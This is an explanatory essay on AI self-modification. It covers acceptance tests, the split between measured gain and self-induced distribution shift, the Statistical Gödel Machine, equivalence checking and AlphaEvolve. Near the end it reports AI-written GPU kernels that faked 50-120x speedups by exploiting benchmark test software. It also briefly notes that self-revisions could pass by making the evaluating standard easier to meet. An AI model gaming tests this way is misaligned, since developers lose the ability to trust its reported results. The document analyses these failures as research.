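# Which Kinds of AI Self-Modification Are Sensitive to Self-Induced Distribution Shift

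## Self-modification, acceptance tests and distribution shift

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes, or helps to make, to its own code, weights, tools, memory or successor. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. In recursive self-improvement, these changes compound because each one produces a system that is better at making the next. The idea was proposed decades before any machine could attempt it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, traces it to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" argument of the 1960s and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003.

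In 2026, AI self-modification mostly happens through tools, training and successor models, rather than through a single program rewriting its own source code. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Anthropic does have a model that wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, including code that goes into building later models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), turning an idea into a better model requires researchers to design the improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that worked to a core training run. AI agents now contribute to many of these steps.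 By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic has begun to publish a figure for AI's share of its AI research and development, as described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude "leads" 26% of that work and is not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured. So "self-modification" is often a loose term, because the model that writes the training code and the model that the training run produces are different systems, and people are involved in the steps between them.

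A system can produce better output without being modified. Chen and colleagues sort methods of improvement by how long their effects last. When a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, the benefit lasts only for that episode. Some systems update their weights while in use, and those updates last for a session. Edits to the software around the model can accumulate indefinitely. This software, called the scaffold or harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory stores and control code that turn a bare model into an agent, which can act, observe the result and act again. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the hands do more without making them more skilful. How far a rewritten scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do is an open question.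 The three researchers propose an experiment to find out but have not run it.

### Proof and measurement

Something has to decide whether to keep a change. The Gödel machine is the strict answer. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that acts in the world, however badly, and one that searches for proofs. The searcher looks for a piece of code that would rewrite the program, together with a proof that running this code now yields higher utility than carrying on with the search. Utility typically means the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment to the end of its life, with the cost of computation counted in. In simplified notation, the machine needs a theorem of the form

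$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

and once it has one, it may rewrite any of its software, the proof searcher included. "Do not switch" means "keep searching", so the right-hand side already contains the value of every better rewrite that the search might turn up later. This is why Schmidhuber can prove, assuming consistent axioms, that an accepted change is the best available given the machine's resources and its initial searcher, and more than the first small gain to come along.

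The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the utility function and how the environment produces new inputs in response to the machine's outputs. A proof that a rewrite increases utility therefore covers the world after the rewrite, including the rewritten machine's effects on it. This reading is an inference from Schmidhuber's definition of utility, and it holds only as far as the environment axioms are true.

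The drawback is that the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove useful. Some proofs may be easy. Schmidhuber suggests the example of a rewrite that would double the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, where the time saved over a long life plainly exceeds the time the rewrite takes. But nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new prompt will help an agent repair other people's software.

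Working systems test modifications instead of proving that they help. An acceptance test is the rule that decides from measured performance whether a modified version, the candidate, replaces the version now in use, the incumbent. The simplest such rule runs both on the same tasks and keeps the one with the higher score. Several self-editing coding agents use rules of this general kind, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces the proof with benchmark scores. *SGM* (2025), whose title stands for "Statistical Gödel Machine", recovers part of the rigour of proof by setting an error budget for a whole sequence of changes, which limits the probability of ever accepting one that brings no improvement. However, the guarantee applies to "a specified objective", so if that objective is the average score on a certain mix of tasks, the guarantee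 covers only that mix.

In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues survey, an automatic signal scores the changes, while humans audit the outcomes and control deployment. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and contrast it with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery by which it improves.

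### A coding agent that edits its own scaffold

Consider a software company that uses a coding agent to fix reported bugs. The agent's model is frozen, but the agent can edit its own scaffold. At first it can change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which is slow and expensive for long files, so the developers send it bugs in short ones. The agent then writes itself a tool that replaces only the lines that need changing. To decide whether to keep the tool, the company tests the agent without it (the incumbent) and with it (the candidate) on 200 archived bugs that the agent received over the past few months. The incumbent fixes 120 and the candidate fixes 134, so the company installs the candidate.

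The company and its figures are invented, but the tool has a real counterpart. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that could at first only overwrite files and quickly built "smart" editing tools, which work on line ranges and on diffs (records of the lines that differ between two versions). For one of the benchmarks, the researchers took two consecutive versions of a real software project, gave the agent the earlier one, and asked it to edit a file to match the later one.

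Edits like this can make a large difference. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes, in its history of such agents, that what a model can inspect, change and run depends heavily on its tools and the protocol through which it works. These edits can also escape notice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that current safety frameworks test models inside good scaffolds but schedule reassessment around training, so nobody examines a scaffold that changes between assessments.

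The 200 archived bugs are a sample from the test distribution, the mix of situations on which the company runs its acceptance test. The company cares about how the agent performs on the deployment distribution, the mix the agent meets in use, but has measured its performance on the test distribution.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a system was trained or tested on and the mix it handles afterwards. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it, for a model that predicts an answer $Y$ from an input $X$, as a difference in the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ between the two settings. The paper's example is an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings, which people do easily but the classifier may fail to do.

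In that example the inputs change but the right answers don't, since a painted chair is still a chair. This is covariate shift, in which $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. If the classifier had to say whether the telephone in a picture was the newest model on sale, the right answer for the same photograph would change from one year to the next. Either kind of shift can raise or lower a system's performance, depending on whether the new cases are easier or harder.

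Machine-learning methods commonly assume that a system's outputs do not influence its later inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. The paper's example is a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing who its users are, which is a form of covariate shift. A media outlet that runs inflammatory material, for instance, may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, accuracy rises even though the recommender has not become better at predicting any individual reader. The recommender may also cause concept shift by changing what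 a particular user wants. The paper cites evidence that people who have seen a fake news story find it more believable afterwards, and presumably take more interest in it.

Krueger and colleagues are mainly concerned with incentives, and their experiments test whether a learning algorithm will come to exploit such effects. But a shift can make an acceptance test's result out of date even when it is a side effect that doesn't benefit the system. The shift doesn't have to be harmful either. They give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the drivers brake and avoid the collision, the system has made its own prediction false. Its deployment distribution then contains fewer crashes than the old records, as its makers intended.

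Self-induced distribution shift is a change in the deployment distribution caused by a system's own behaviour or modification. This is slightly broader than the definition of Krueger and colleagues, which covers an algorithm's predictions or behaviour, but a modification mostly affects the world through the behaviour it alters. Such shift is a problem for acceptance tests in self-improvement because the shift that a candidate causes by replacing the incumbent begins when the candidate goes into use, after the test is over.

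### Three explanations for one disappointing month

Suppose a month after the company installs the new editing tool, the agent's success rate has dropped well below the 67% it reached on the archived bugs. Self-induced shift could explain the drop, but it is easy to confuse with two other possible explanations.

The company may have moved all its code to a new version of the programming language that month. The bugs now look different, but they would have changed just as much if the company had rejected the candidate. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction with a crash-prediction algorithm that learned from summer data and then meets snowy roads, since it would have snowed regardless of the algorithm. An outside change like this makes both scores out of date, but it need not reverse the ranking, because the incumbent would have had to handle the new language version too.

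Or the developers may have noticed that the agent now handles long files cheaply, and started to send it bugs from the largest and oldest parts of the code. None of the 200 archived bugs came from there, because nobody sent such bugs to the incumbent. This shift is self-induced, because the short files would have kept arriving if the company had kept the incumbent. The candidate's lead of 14 bugs was measured on short files, so it is weak evidence about the agent's current work.

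The mix of bugs may also have stayed the same. The agent may instead have overfit to a fixed test by trying hundreds of scaffold edits against the same 200 bugs and keeping the one that happened to suit them. The standard guard is to score the chosen edit on problems that weren't used to select it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) use 48 problems from a programming benchmark to guide a search among scaffold edits, then report the chosen agent's score on 100 other problems from it. A candidate that only fits the first set should lose its advantage on the second.

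New problems from the old source offer no such protection against self-induced shift. If the company draws another 200 bugs from its archive, those will also come from short files, and the candidate will very likely win again. A larger sample would only make the company more certain of how the candidate performs on short files. A bad month could have all three causes at once, and the company could not tell from the success rate alone how much each contributed.

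In the long-files case, the company's sample matched the agent's work at the time and its count was correct, but the new tool then changed the work. Other edits to the same scaffold might have left the incoming bugs unchanged, and the lead of 14 would have carried over. For which changes does a passed test still predict performance once the change is in place?

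## The argument that self-induced shift slows self-improvement

A test on the incumbent's work can answer only part of that question. Write $U(s, D)$ for the average score of system $s$ on distribution $D$, with each score between 0 and 1, and $D(s)$ for the mix of situations that $s$ meets in use. The company wants to know how the candidate will do on the work it will get, compared with how the incumbent does on the work it gets now. That difference splits into two parts:

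$$\underbrace{U(\text{new}, D(\text{new})) - U(\text{old}, D(\text{old}))}_{\text{true gain}} = \underbrace{U(\text{new}, D(\text{old})) - U(\text{old}, D(\text{old}))}_{\text{measured gain}} + \underbrace{U(\text{new}, D(\text{new})) - U(\text{new}, D(\text{old}))}_{\text{shift term}}$$

The equation holds for any change to any system, because the right-hand side only adds and subtracts $U(\text{new}, D(\text{old}))$. The measured gain is the change in $U$ when the new system replaces the old one on the same work, and the company can estimate it from the 200 archived bugs. The shift term is the change in $U$ when the new system's work changes from $D(\text{old})$ to $D(\text{new})$. The company has no data on this term before installing the tool.

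Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same split in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, for agents that rewrite their own scaffold around a frozen model. They define $D(s)$ as the mix of tasks once the stream has settled under $s$. They hold outside conditions fixed when they compare two agents, so an event like the company's move to a new language version doesn't count toward the shift term.

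A similar split appeared earlier in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) estimates how much a new policy (the rule a system uses to pick its actions) would improve on the old one. The estimate is based on the new policy's choices in the situations the old policy visits, and does not account for how the new policy would change those visits.

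The shift term can't be arbitrarily large, because it depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no cases in common. If no bugs came from long files before and a tenth do now, with the rest of the mix unchanged, the distance is 0.1. For scores between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues prove that

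$$|\text{shift term}| \le \mathrm{TV}(D(\text{new}), D(\text{old}))$$

Turning one mix into the other means replacing a share of the cases equal to the distance between the mixes, and each replacement can change the score for that case by at most 1. If the candidate's expected score is only 0.5 higher on its best task than on its worst, each replacement changes the expected score for that case by at most 0.5, so the bound halves.

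### A measured gain that disappears

Suppose the incumbent scores 0.60 on the old conditions and the candidate scores 0.64. After the company installs the candidate, nine-tenths of its cases look like the old ones, and it still averages 0.64 on them. The other tenth are unfamiliar, and it scores 0.20 on those. Its average is then

$$0.9 \times 0.64 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.596$$

The measured gain was 0.040, the shift term is −0.044, and the true gain is −0.004.

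These numbers are invented and close to the break-even point. When a share $p$ of the new cases is unfamiliar and the rest keep their old mix, the shift term is $p(b - a)$, where $a$ is the candidate's score on the old cases and $b$ is its score on the unfamiliar ones. There would still have been a net gain if the candidate had scored above 0.24 on the unfamiliar cases, or if they had made up less than about 9% of its work. So a modest share of hard cases can cancel an ordinary gain, but the example gives no reason to think this usually happens.

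A developer who knew only the distance, 0.1, would have to allow for a shift term anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1. To be sure of any true gain, they would need a measured gain above 0.1, two and a half times the gain they measured.

It also matters what $U$ counts. Suppose the incumbent received 1,000 bugs a month and fixed 600. If hard bugs displace easy ones, the candidate fixes 596 and the company is slightly worse off. But if the developers keep sending the same 1,000 bugs and add 111 hard ones that they used to fix by hand, the candidate fixes about 662, even though its average is still 0.596. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence that a change was a mistake, and anyone who uses the decomposition to argue that self-improvement stalls has to justify tracking the average.

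### What an acceptance test can guarantee

The Statistical Gödel Machine shows how much a careful test can establish about the measured gain. In *SGM*, which Xuening Wu and colleagues posted in October 2025 and later revised, a proposer suggests a candidate, a harness runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases, and a gate accepts or rejects the candidate. The revised paper's experiments use an error budget, $\delta$, of 5% for the whole sequence of changes, and the $k$-th confirmation test gets $\delta / [k(k+1)]$ of it. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%. A failed confirmation still uses up its allowance.

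Suppose the coding agent's lead of 14 bugs comes from the candidate fixing 24 archived bugs that the incumbent doesn't, and the incumbent fixing 10 that the candidate doesn't. If neither version were better, a split at least this favourable to the candidate would occur about 1.2% of the time. The gate would accept the tool if this were the agent's first confirmation, where the allowance is 2.5%, but would reject it on the same evidence if it were the second, where the allowance is 0.83%.

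The theorem behind this is short. Let $\mu_k$ be the candidate's true average advantage over the incumbent on the evaluation distribution, and $\alpha_k$ the allowance. Assume that whatever has happened so far, the $k$-th test accepts a candidate with $\mu_k \le 0$ with probability at most $\alpha_k$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the gate ever accepts a candidate with } \mu_k \le 0) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta$$

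The proof uses only the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events depend on one another. A corollary is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the incumbent's score never falls, provided the objective stays fixed and the developer installs exactly the version that passed.

In terms of the decomposition, $\mu_k$ is the measured gain without sampling error. The theorem doesn't include the shift term. *SGM* acknowledges that if the distribution changes, the guarantee needs "a new valid sampling argument", and dividing time into periods with a budget for each doesn't supply one.

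Its main controlled experiment concerns quadrature, the numerical approximation of integrals. There are 36 integrals over the interval from 0 to 1. Thirty-two are of sine waves, at eight frequencies and four phases, and four are of powers of $x$. The system being modified is a standard routine, Simpson's rule, which cuts the interval into pieces and fits a curve to each. It can use any of seven piece counts, and a proposal moves it one or two places along that list. An integral counts as a success if the error is within a set tolerance. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs under each acceptance rule, with these results at a tolerance of one in a thousand:

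| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Integrals within tolerance at the end | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening test only | 76.5% | 75.82% | about 320 |
| Screening, then a separate confirmation each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| SGM (confirmations share one budget) | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Confirmation clearly helps here, but the shared budget does no better than separate confirmations and uses slightly more evaluations. At a tolerance of one in ten thousand, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as SGM, 60.96%, with less than a third of the evaluations.

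The experiment provides little evidence about self-induced shift because it involves none. The target is the same 36 integrals before and after every change, and a better integration routine cannot alter them. If people responded to a more accurate routine by sending it functions that oscillate faster, the certificate would still apply only to the original 36 integrals.

*SGM* also reports a real learning run with an image classifier. In each of two rounds, the researchers trained three continuations of the incumbent at different learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) and ran confirmation on the best one, using 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The first candidate gained 11.9 percentage points and replaced the incumbent. The second had gained 0.43 points on the images used to select it but was 0.016 points behind the incumbent in confirmation,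 so the incumbent stayed. Here too, the pool of images was the same throughout.

Even the measured gain is easy to overstate. The first version of the paper described a 5.5-point improvement on one image benchmark as certified. The revision says that this figure used a different baseline and that the matched comparison gives 1.5 points. It also no longer counts the gain first reported on a second benchmark, because the statistical bounds shown for it were below zero.

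Strict testing can slow a system down even without distribution shift. In simulated sequences of proposals, SGM accepted a non-improving change in 0.15–0.20% of runs, against 3.35–3.95% for separate confirmations, but it finished with lower utility in all four settings because it rejected more useful changes. Nearly all the additional non-improving changes it avoided had no effect, so accepting them would have done no harm. The paper also proves that if each test can gather only limited evidence, a system that spends a finite budget as SGM does will eventually stop accepting changes, although the bound is far too loose to predict when.

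*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a more basic limit. When proposals can refer to the system that judges them, no test that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement. A developer can avoid this limit by restricting both the evaluation and the number of proposals and then checking exhaustively, but the result holds only for the restricted score. These difficulties concern the measured gain, and they would remain even if every candidate were given the same work as its predecessor.

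### Five premises

The shift argument adds a second source of delay. What is at stake is the forecast of an intelligence explosion in under a year, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes as a premise of the *AI 2027* scenario and the essay *Situational Awareness*. Written out, the argument against such a pace runs:

1. Developers accept a change because of how the candidate scores under the incumbent's conditions.
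2. The change alters those conditions.
3. Scores under the old conditions do not bound scores under the new ones.
4. Finding out how the candidate does under the new conditions takes time.
5. Most of the improvements that matter are changes like this.

Therefore self-improvement can go no faster than developers can re-test in the real world. This argument is a reconstruction that combines pieces from different literatures.

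**Developers test on old conditions.** This fairly describes normal practice. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) measures an agent after each round of improvement by its expected score on tasks from a held-out evaluation distribution. The definition doesn't adjust that distribution when the agent changes. The survey also recommends validation that goes beyond static benchmarks.

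Theoretical work often makes the same assumption that the data distribution stays fixed. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a self-modifying agent keeps its ability to learn from data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity (roughly, flexibility) of the models it can turn itself into. The proof assumes independent examples from one unchanging distribution.

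Better practice narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Cai and colleagues' procedure collects fresh tasks after every accepted change, so the next candidate is tested on current tasks. But those tasks come from the version already in use, and nobody can observe the tasks the candidate would receive until somebody adopts it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends developing canary deployment, in which a new version handles a small share of live work before it handles the rest. This tests the candidate in use, but it may miss slow changes in what users send, since developers who have had the editing tool for two days probably haven't changed which bugs they send.

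**The change alters the conditions.** This premise holds for some self-modifications but clearly not for others, such as the quadrature routine. *Code as Agent Harness* observes that edits to a scaffold affect the future distribution of the agent's behaviour. That is a weaker point, because an agent can write a better patch for one bug without changing which bugs it meets later. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) comes closer to supporting the premise. It notes that systems which propose their own tasks, choose experiments or revise their own curricula can alter the conditions under which they will later learn, and that this makes it hard to tell a better system from one with easier or different experience. The paper establishes a mechanism, but not how often or how strongly it operates.

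The argument's claim that old scores do not bound new ones is false as stated, because the total variation distance gives such a bound. Similar bounds exist in domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then work on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects standard results in which error on the new data is at most the sum of the error on the old data, a measure of the distance between the two, and the error of the best single model for both. A developer needs some knowledge of the new conditions to use bounds like these, and estimating the last of the three quantities usually requires at least a few labelled examples from those conditions.

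*Trust Region Policy Optimization* restates a result that does not depend on how far the new policy is from the old one. The new policy never does worse than the old one if its expected advantage is zero or more in every state. An action's advantage is how much better it is to take that action now and then follow the old policy than to follow the old policy throughout, so it already accounts for the situations the action leads to. But the condition must also hold in states the old policy never visits, and a test on the old policy's work has no samples from those states.

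The premise should therefore be revised to say that a developer often has no useful limit on the shift before installing a change. Cai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a developer who uses their correction to decide on adoption must bound the effect of the shift in advance, and that samples arriving after adoption can't provide that bound. The allowances for shift also add up over a sequence of changes. If ten accepted changes each have a guaranteed gain of 0.04 before allowing for shift, and the task distributions are 0.03 apart at each step, the guaranteed total gain is 0.10, compared with 0.40 under a fixed distribution.

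### No guarantee is not the same as no gain

The repaired premise is about what a developer can guarantee, but the conclusion is about how fast systems improve. Sengupta (2026) makes this distinction in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* when describing agents that produce their own data, tests and components. Breaking a theorem's assumptions "voids its certificate but does not negate its conclusion", so the bound may still hold, weaken gradually, or fail. Performative prediction is the theory of models whose use changes the data they predict, and Sengupta cites its result that repeated updates can still converge if the shift is small enough.

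In the worked example, if the candidate had scored 0.30 on the unfamiliar cases, its average would have been 0.606, a true gain of 0.006. The change would still have been an improvement, even though the distance bound would not have guaranteed one. The shift term can also be positive. The collision-warning system that Krueger and colleagues describe improves its own conditions, and an agent that asks for clearer bug reports might do the same if its users start to write them.

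This reply is sound, and it weakens the argument considerably. A developer who makes hundreds of changes doesn't need a guarantee for each one, so long as the shift terms are small on average and rarely disastrous. But the reply doesn't show that they are. The pace of self-improvement therefore has to be judged from measurements of the shift term, not from the missing guarantee alone, as in the original argument.

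Another reply is that more capable systems may generalise better. If each new version's score drops less on unfamiliar cases, the shift term shrinks as self-improvement goes on. If the candidate's score on the unfamiliar tenth rose from 0.20 to 0.50, the shift term would go from −0.044 to −0.014, leaving a true gain of 0.026. But capability may also increase the shift, because people can give a better system harder work and more of it. If the unfamiliar share grew to three-tenths at the same time, the shift term would be −0.042 and the gain would vanish again. The reply is plausible, but supporting it would require scores for successive versions of a system on both familiar and newly arrived work, along with the share of each.

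### Whether re-testing sets the pace

When the new conditions depend on people, finding out whether a modification works does take time. The developers in the coding example have to notice that the agent can handle long files before they send it any, and then somebody has to discover whether the fixes work. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time taken by one round of self-improvement the generation time. He shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite at a finite date, is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Such growth would therefore be ruled out if every round had to include a week of real use.

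A minimum time per round would not by itself make self-improvement slow. Ord identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote, and a system that doubled some ability in each weekly round would double it 52 times in a year. A minimum time per round limits the pace only if there is also a limit on how much each round can achieve, and the shift argument doesn't establish such a limit.

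Instead of waiting, developers can install the candidate, begin work on the next one and check the results later. The premises then support the conclusion that self-improvement either is slow or builds on changes whose results haven't been checked. The second option has its own risks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) calls for continual validation as distributions and evaluators drift, because lasting revisions can spread errors with irreversible consequences. For example, restoring last week's scaffold doesn't recall the faulty patches that the agent has already shipped to customers.

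The length of the wait depends on where the system works. An agent that improves its developer's own research code may meet its new conditions within hours. The sceptical essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people rely too heavily on this point, because internal deployment and faster research will not remove most bottlenecks, which it calls "structural, not incidental", and deployment in the wider world is harder still. That is a judgement about how much of the important work happens outside the laboratory, which the decomposition does not settle.

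The last premise, that most important improvements alter their own conditions, is a claim about proportions, so no bound or theorem can establish it. Assessing it requires examining actual kinds of change to see where a shift could occur.

### Four questions about a change

If the candidate gives the same output as the incumbent for every input, then $U(\text{new}, D) = U(\text{old}, D)$ for every distribution $D$, as long as the score ignores time and cost. The distribution can still shift if people use a cheaper system differently, but the shift can't expose a weakness in the candidate's answers that the incumbent didn't have.

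A self-modification can change which situations the system reaches, because the system's actions partly determine its inputs. An agent that can open long files will see their contents, and one that keeps working for fifty steps will face the results of its first forty-nine. The test distribution may include neither situation, even if the same users send the same requests.

A self-modification can change how other people and systems respond to the AI. Developers may send it different bugs, competitors may adapt, and websites may block it as an automated visitor. These reactions change the AI's inputs even if it doesn't reach anything new. They usually take the longest to appear, since someone has to notice the change first.

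A modification can make a test score a worse guide to how well a system does its work, even if the work itself does not change. This can happen when the modification changes the evaluator or tunes the system to the benchmark. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that changes to the parts of a system that generate, evaluate and accept candidates may make earlier verification results inapplicable to later versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that developers need to be able to test standards of behaviour independently of the rule under revision. Otherwise a system could pass because the revision made the standard easier to meet.

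For the editing tool, the answer to the first three questions is yes. It changes the patches the agent writes, brings the agent into files it had never opened, and leads developers to send different bugs. The tool doesn't change the test, but the archive becomes less useful as a guide as the agent's work grows less like what the archive contains. For a change that only made the agent's existing file operations faster, with identical results, the answer to the first question would be no, and the answers to the rest would probably be no too.

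## Changes that keep behaviour the same and make it cheaper

Suppose the company speeds up the coding agent's file operations, so that they return the same contents in half the time, and the developers keep sending the bugs they would have sent anyway. The agent's first step on each bug is then the same as before. The code it is working on responds in the same way, so the second step starts from the same situation, and so on until the agent submits a patch. The faster agent meets exactly the situations that the slower one would have met. That makes $D(\text{new})$ equal to $D(\text{old})$, and the shift term is

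$$U(\text{new}, D(\text{new})) - U(\text{new}, D(\text{old})) = 0$$

The measured gain is also 0, because $U$ doesn't include time or cost. The company adopts the change to save money, and patch quality doesn't change.

This follows from the definitions alone, but only if "the same" is read strictly. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities, so the candidate must give every possible output the same probability as the incumbent did. It must also be true that nothing around the agent reacts to its speed. If a colleague is editing a file while the agent works, a faster agent may read the old version where a slower one would have read the new one.

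The size of the saving, however, depends on which files the agent handles. File operations that are twice as fast on short files may be no faster on long ones. If long files start to arrive, the company will save less than it expected from its test, although the patches will be as good as the old agent's would have been on the same files.

### How to show that two programs behave the same

The strongest evidence that a change keeps behaviour the same is a proof that the old and new programs give the same output for every input. Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers as the strongest improvement signal and a model's self-assessment as the weakest, and observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the signals are strongest. No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so practical checkers handle only certain kinds of programs.

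*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. GPUs are the chips that run most large AI models, and a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Volta is sound, meaning that it never certifies two kernels as equivalent when they differ. It is also complete for a defined class of kernels, meaning that it can confirm every equivalent pair in that class.

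A proof about a kernel can be trusted only as far as it describes the hardware accurately. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) identifies AI-written kernels that pass both ordinary tests and verification methods that assume exact arithmetic, but fail with the rounded arithmetic that chips use. The paper's proofs cover rounded arithmetic for a broad set of basic kernels, under explicit assumptions.

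Compilers raise the same problem, because they rewrite programs to make them faster while translating them into machine instructions. Engineers can prove a whole compiler correct once, or use translation validation, which checks each output against its input. Small local rewrites are especially error-prone, and *Alive-FP* (Menendez, Nagarakatte and Gupta, 2016) automates the verification of a class of them that involve floating-point arithmetic. Translation validation can't find mistakes in the source program, and it can't be used without one. *LARK* (2026) points out that AI-written kernels have no source program, because their only specification is a high-level module in a different language.

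It is much easier to run both programs on the same inputs and require every bit of the output to match. Once engineers have removed harmless randomness, such as threads finishing in a different order, a single mismatch shows that the programs differ. But programs that pass may still differ on untested inputs, and requiring an exact match also rules out many useful kernels just because they round differently.

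Developers who can't require a candidate kernel to match the incumbent bit for bit can test it on random inputs and accept it if its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the incumbent's. If a kernel is wrong on a fraction $q$ of such inputs, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-q)^n$. A kernel that is wrong on one input in a hundred passes 100 tests about 37% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 passes in a row.

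Distribution shift matters again when developers check a change by random testing instead of proof. Unlike a proof, which covers every input, a random test covers only the distribution it samples from. If a kernel fails only on very long inputs and the test samples few of those, developers may not discover the fault until users start sending long inputs.

Tests are even less reliable when a system searches for kernels that will pass them. *LARK* reports that kernels that pass the checks of KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written kernels, have achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the software that runs the test. Similarly, some of the speedups that the company Sakana AI reported for AI-written kernels in 2025 came from faults in its test. Such kernels never preserved behaviour, so they are evidence against the tests but don't weaken the result for changes that do preserve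 it.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has made its own underlying model cheaper to train (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from a database, puts it in a prompt with other versions and their scores, and sends it to a Gemini model, which proposes an edit. AlphaEvolve then applies the edit, runs the evaluation function and stores the result.

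The database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones so that the search continues to explore. Quick tests eliminate weak candidates before they reach the tests that need more compute. The search also needs comparatively few samples from the language models, only thousands, so it can spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single new solution.

One target was a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tile size, but could not alter the mathematical operation. The team collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, optimised running time on half of them, and tested the resulting rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with a rule designed by experts,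 and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel is a small part of training. When an operation takes a fraction $f$ of the running time and becomes $s$ times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole run:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

*AutoKernel* (2026) gives the example of a kernel that takes 60% of the running time. Making that kernel 1.5 times faster makes the whole run 1.25 times faster. AlphaEvolve's two percentages imply that the kernel it sped up took about a twentieth of Gemini's training time.

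AlphaEvolve worked on four parts of Google's computing systems, and one of the four changes clearly does not preserve behaviour:

| Change | Reported result | Evidence of sameness | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile sizes in a matrix kernel | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini training time down 1% | The search could not alter the operation | Yes, except perhaps for rounding |
| Kernel for the attention step of a language model | 32% faster | Random inputs during the search, then experts' confirmation for all inputs | Yes, except perhaps for rounding |
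| Arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip | Fewer unnecessary bits | Verification, and validation by the chip's designers | Yes |
| Rule for scheduling data-centre jobs | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | None, since the choices differ | No |

The scheduling rule helps decide which machine gets each new job. If the job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

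$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

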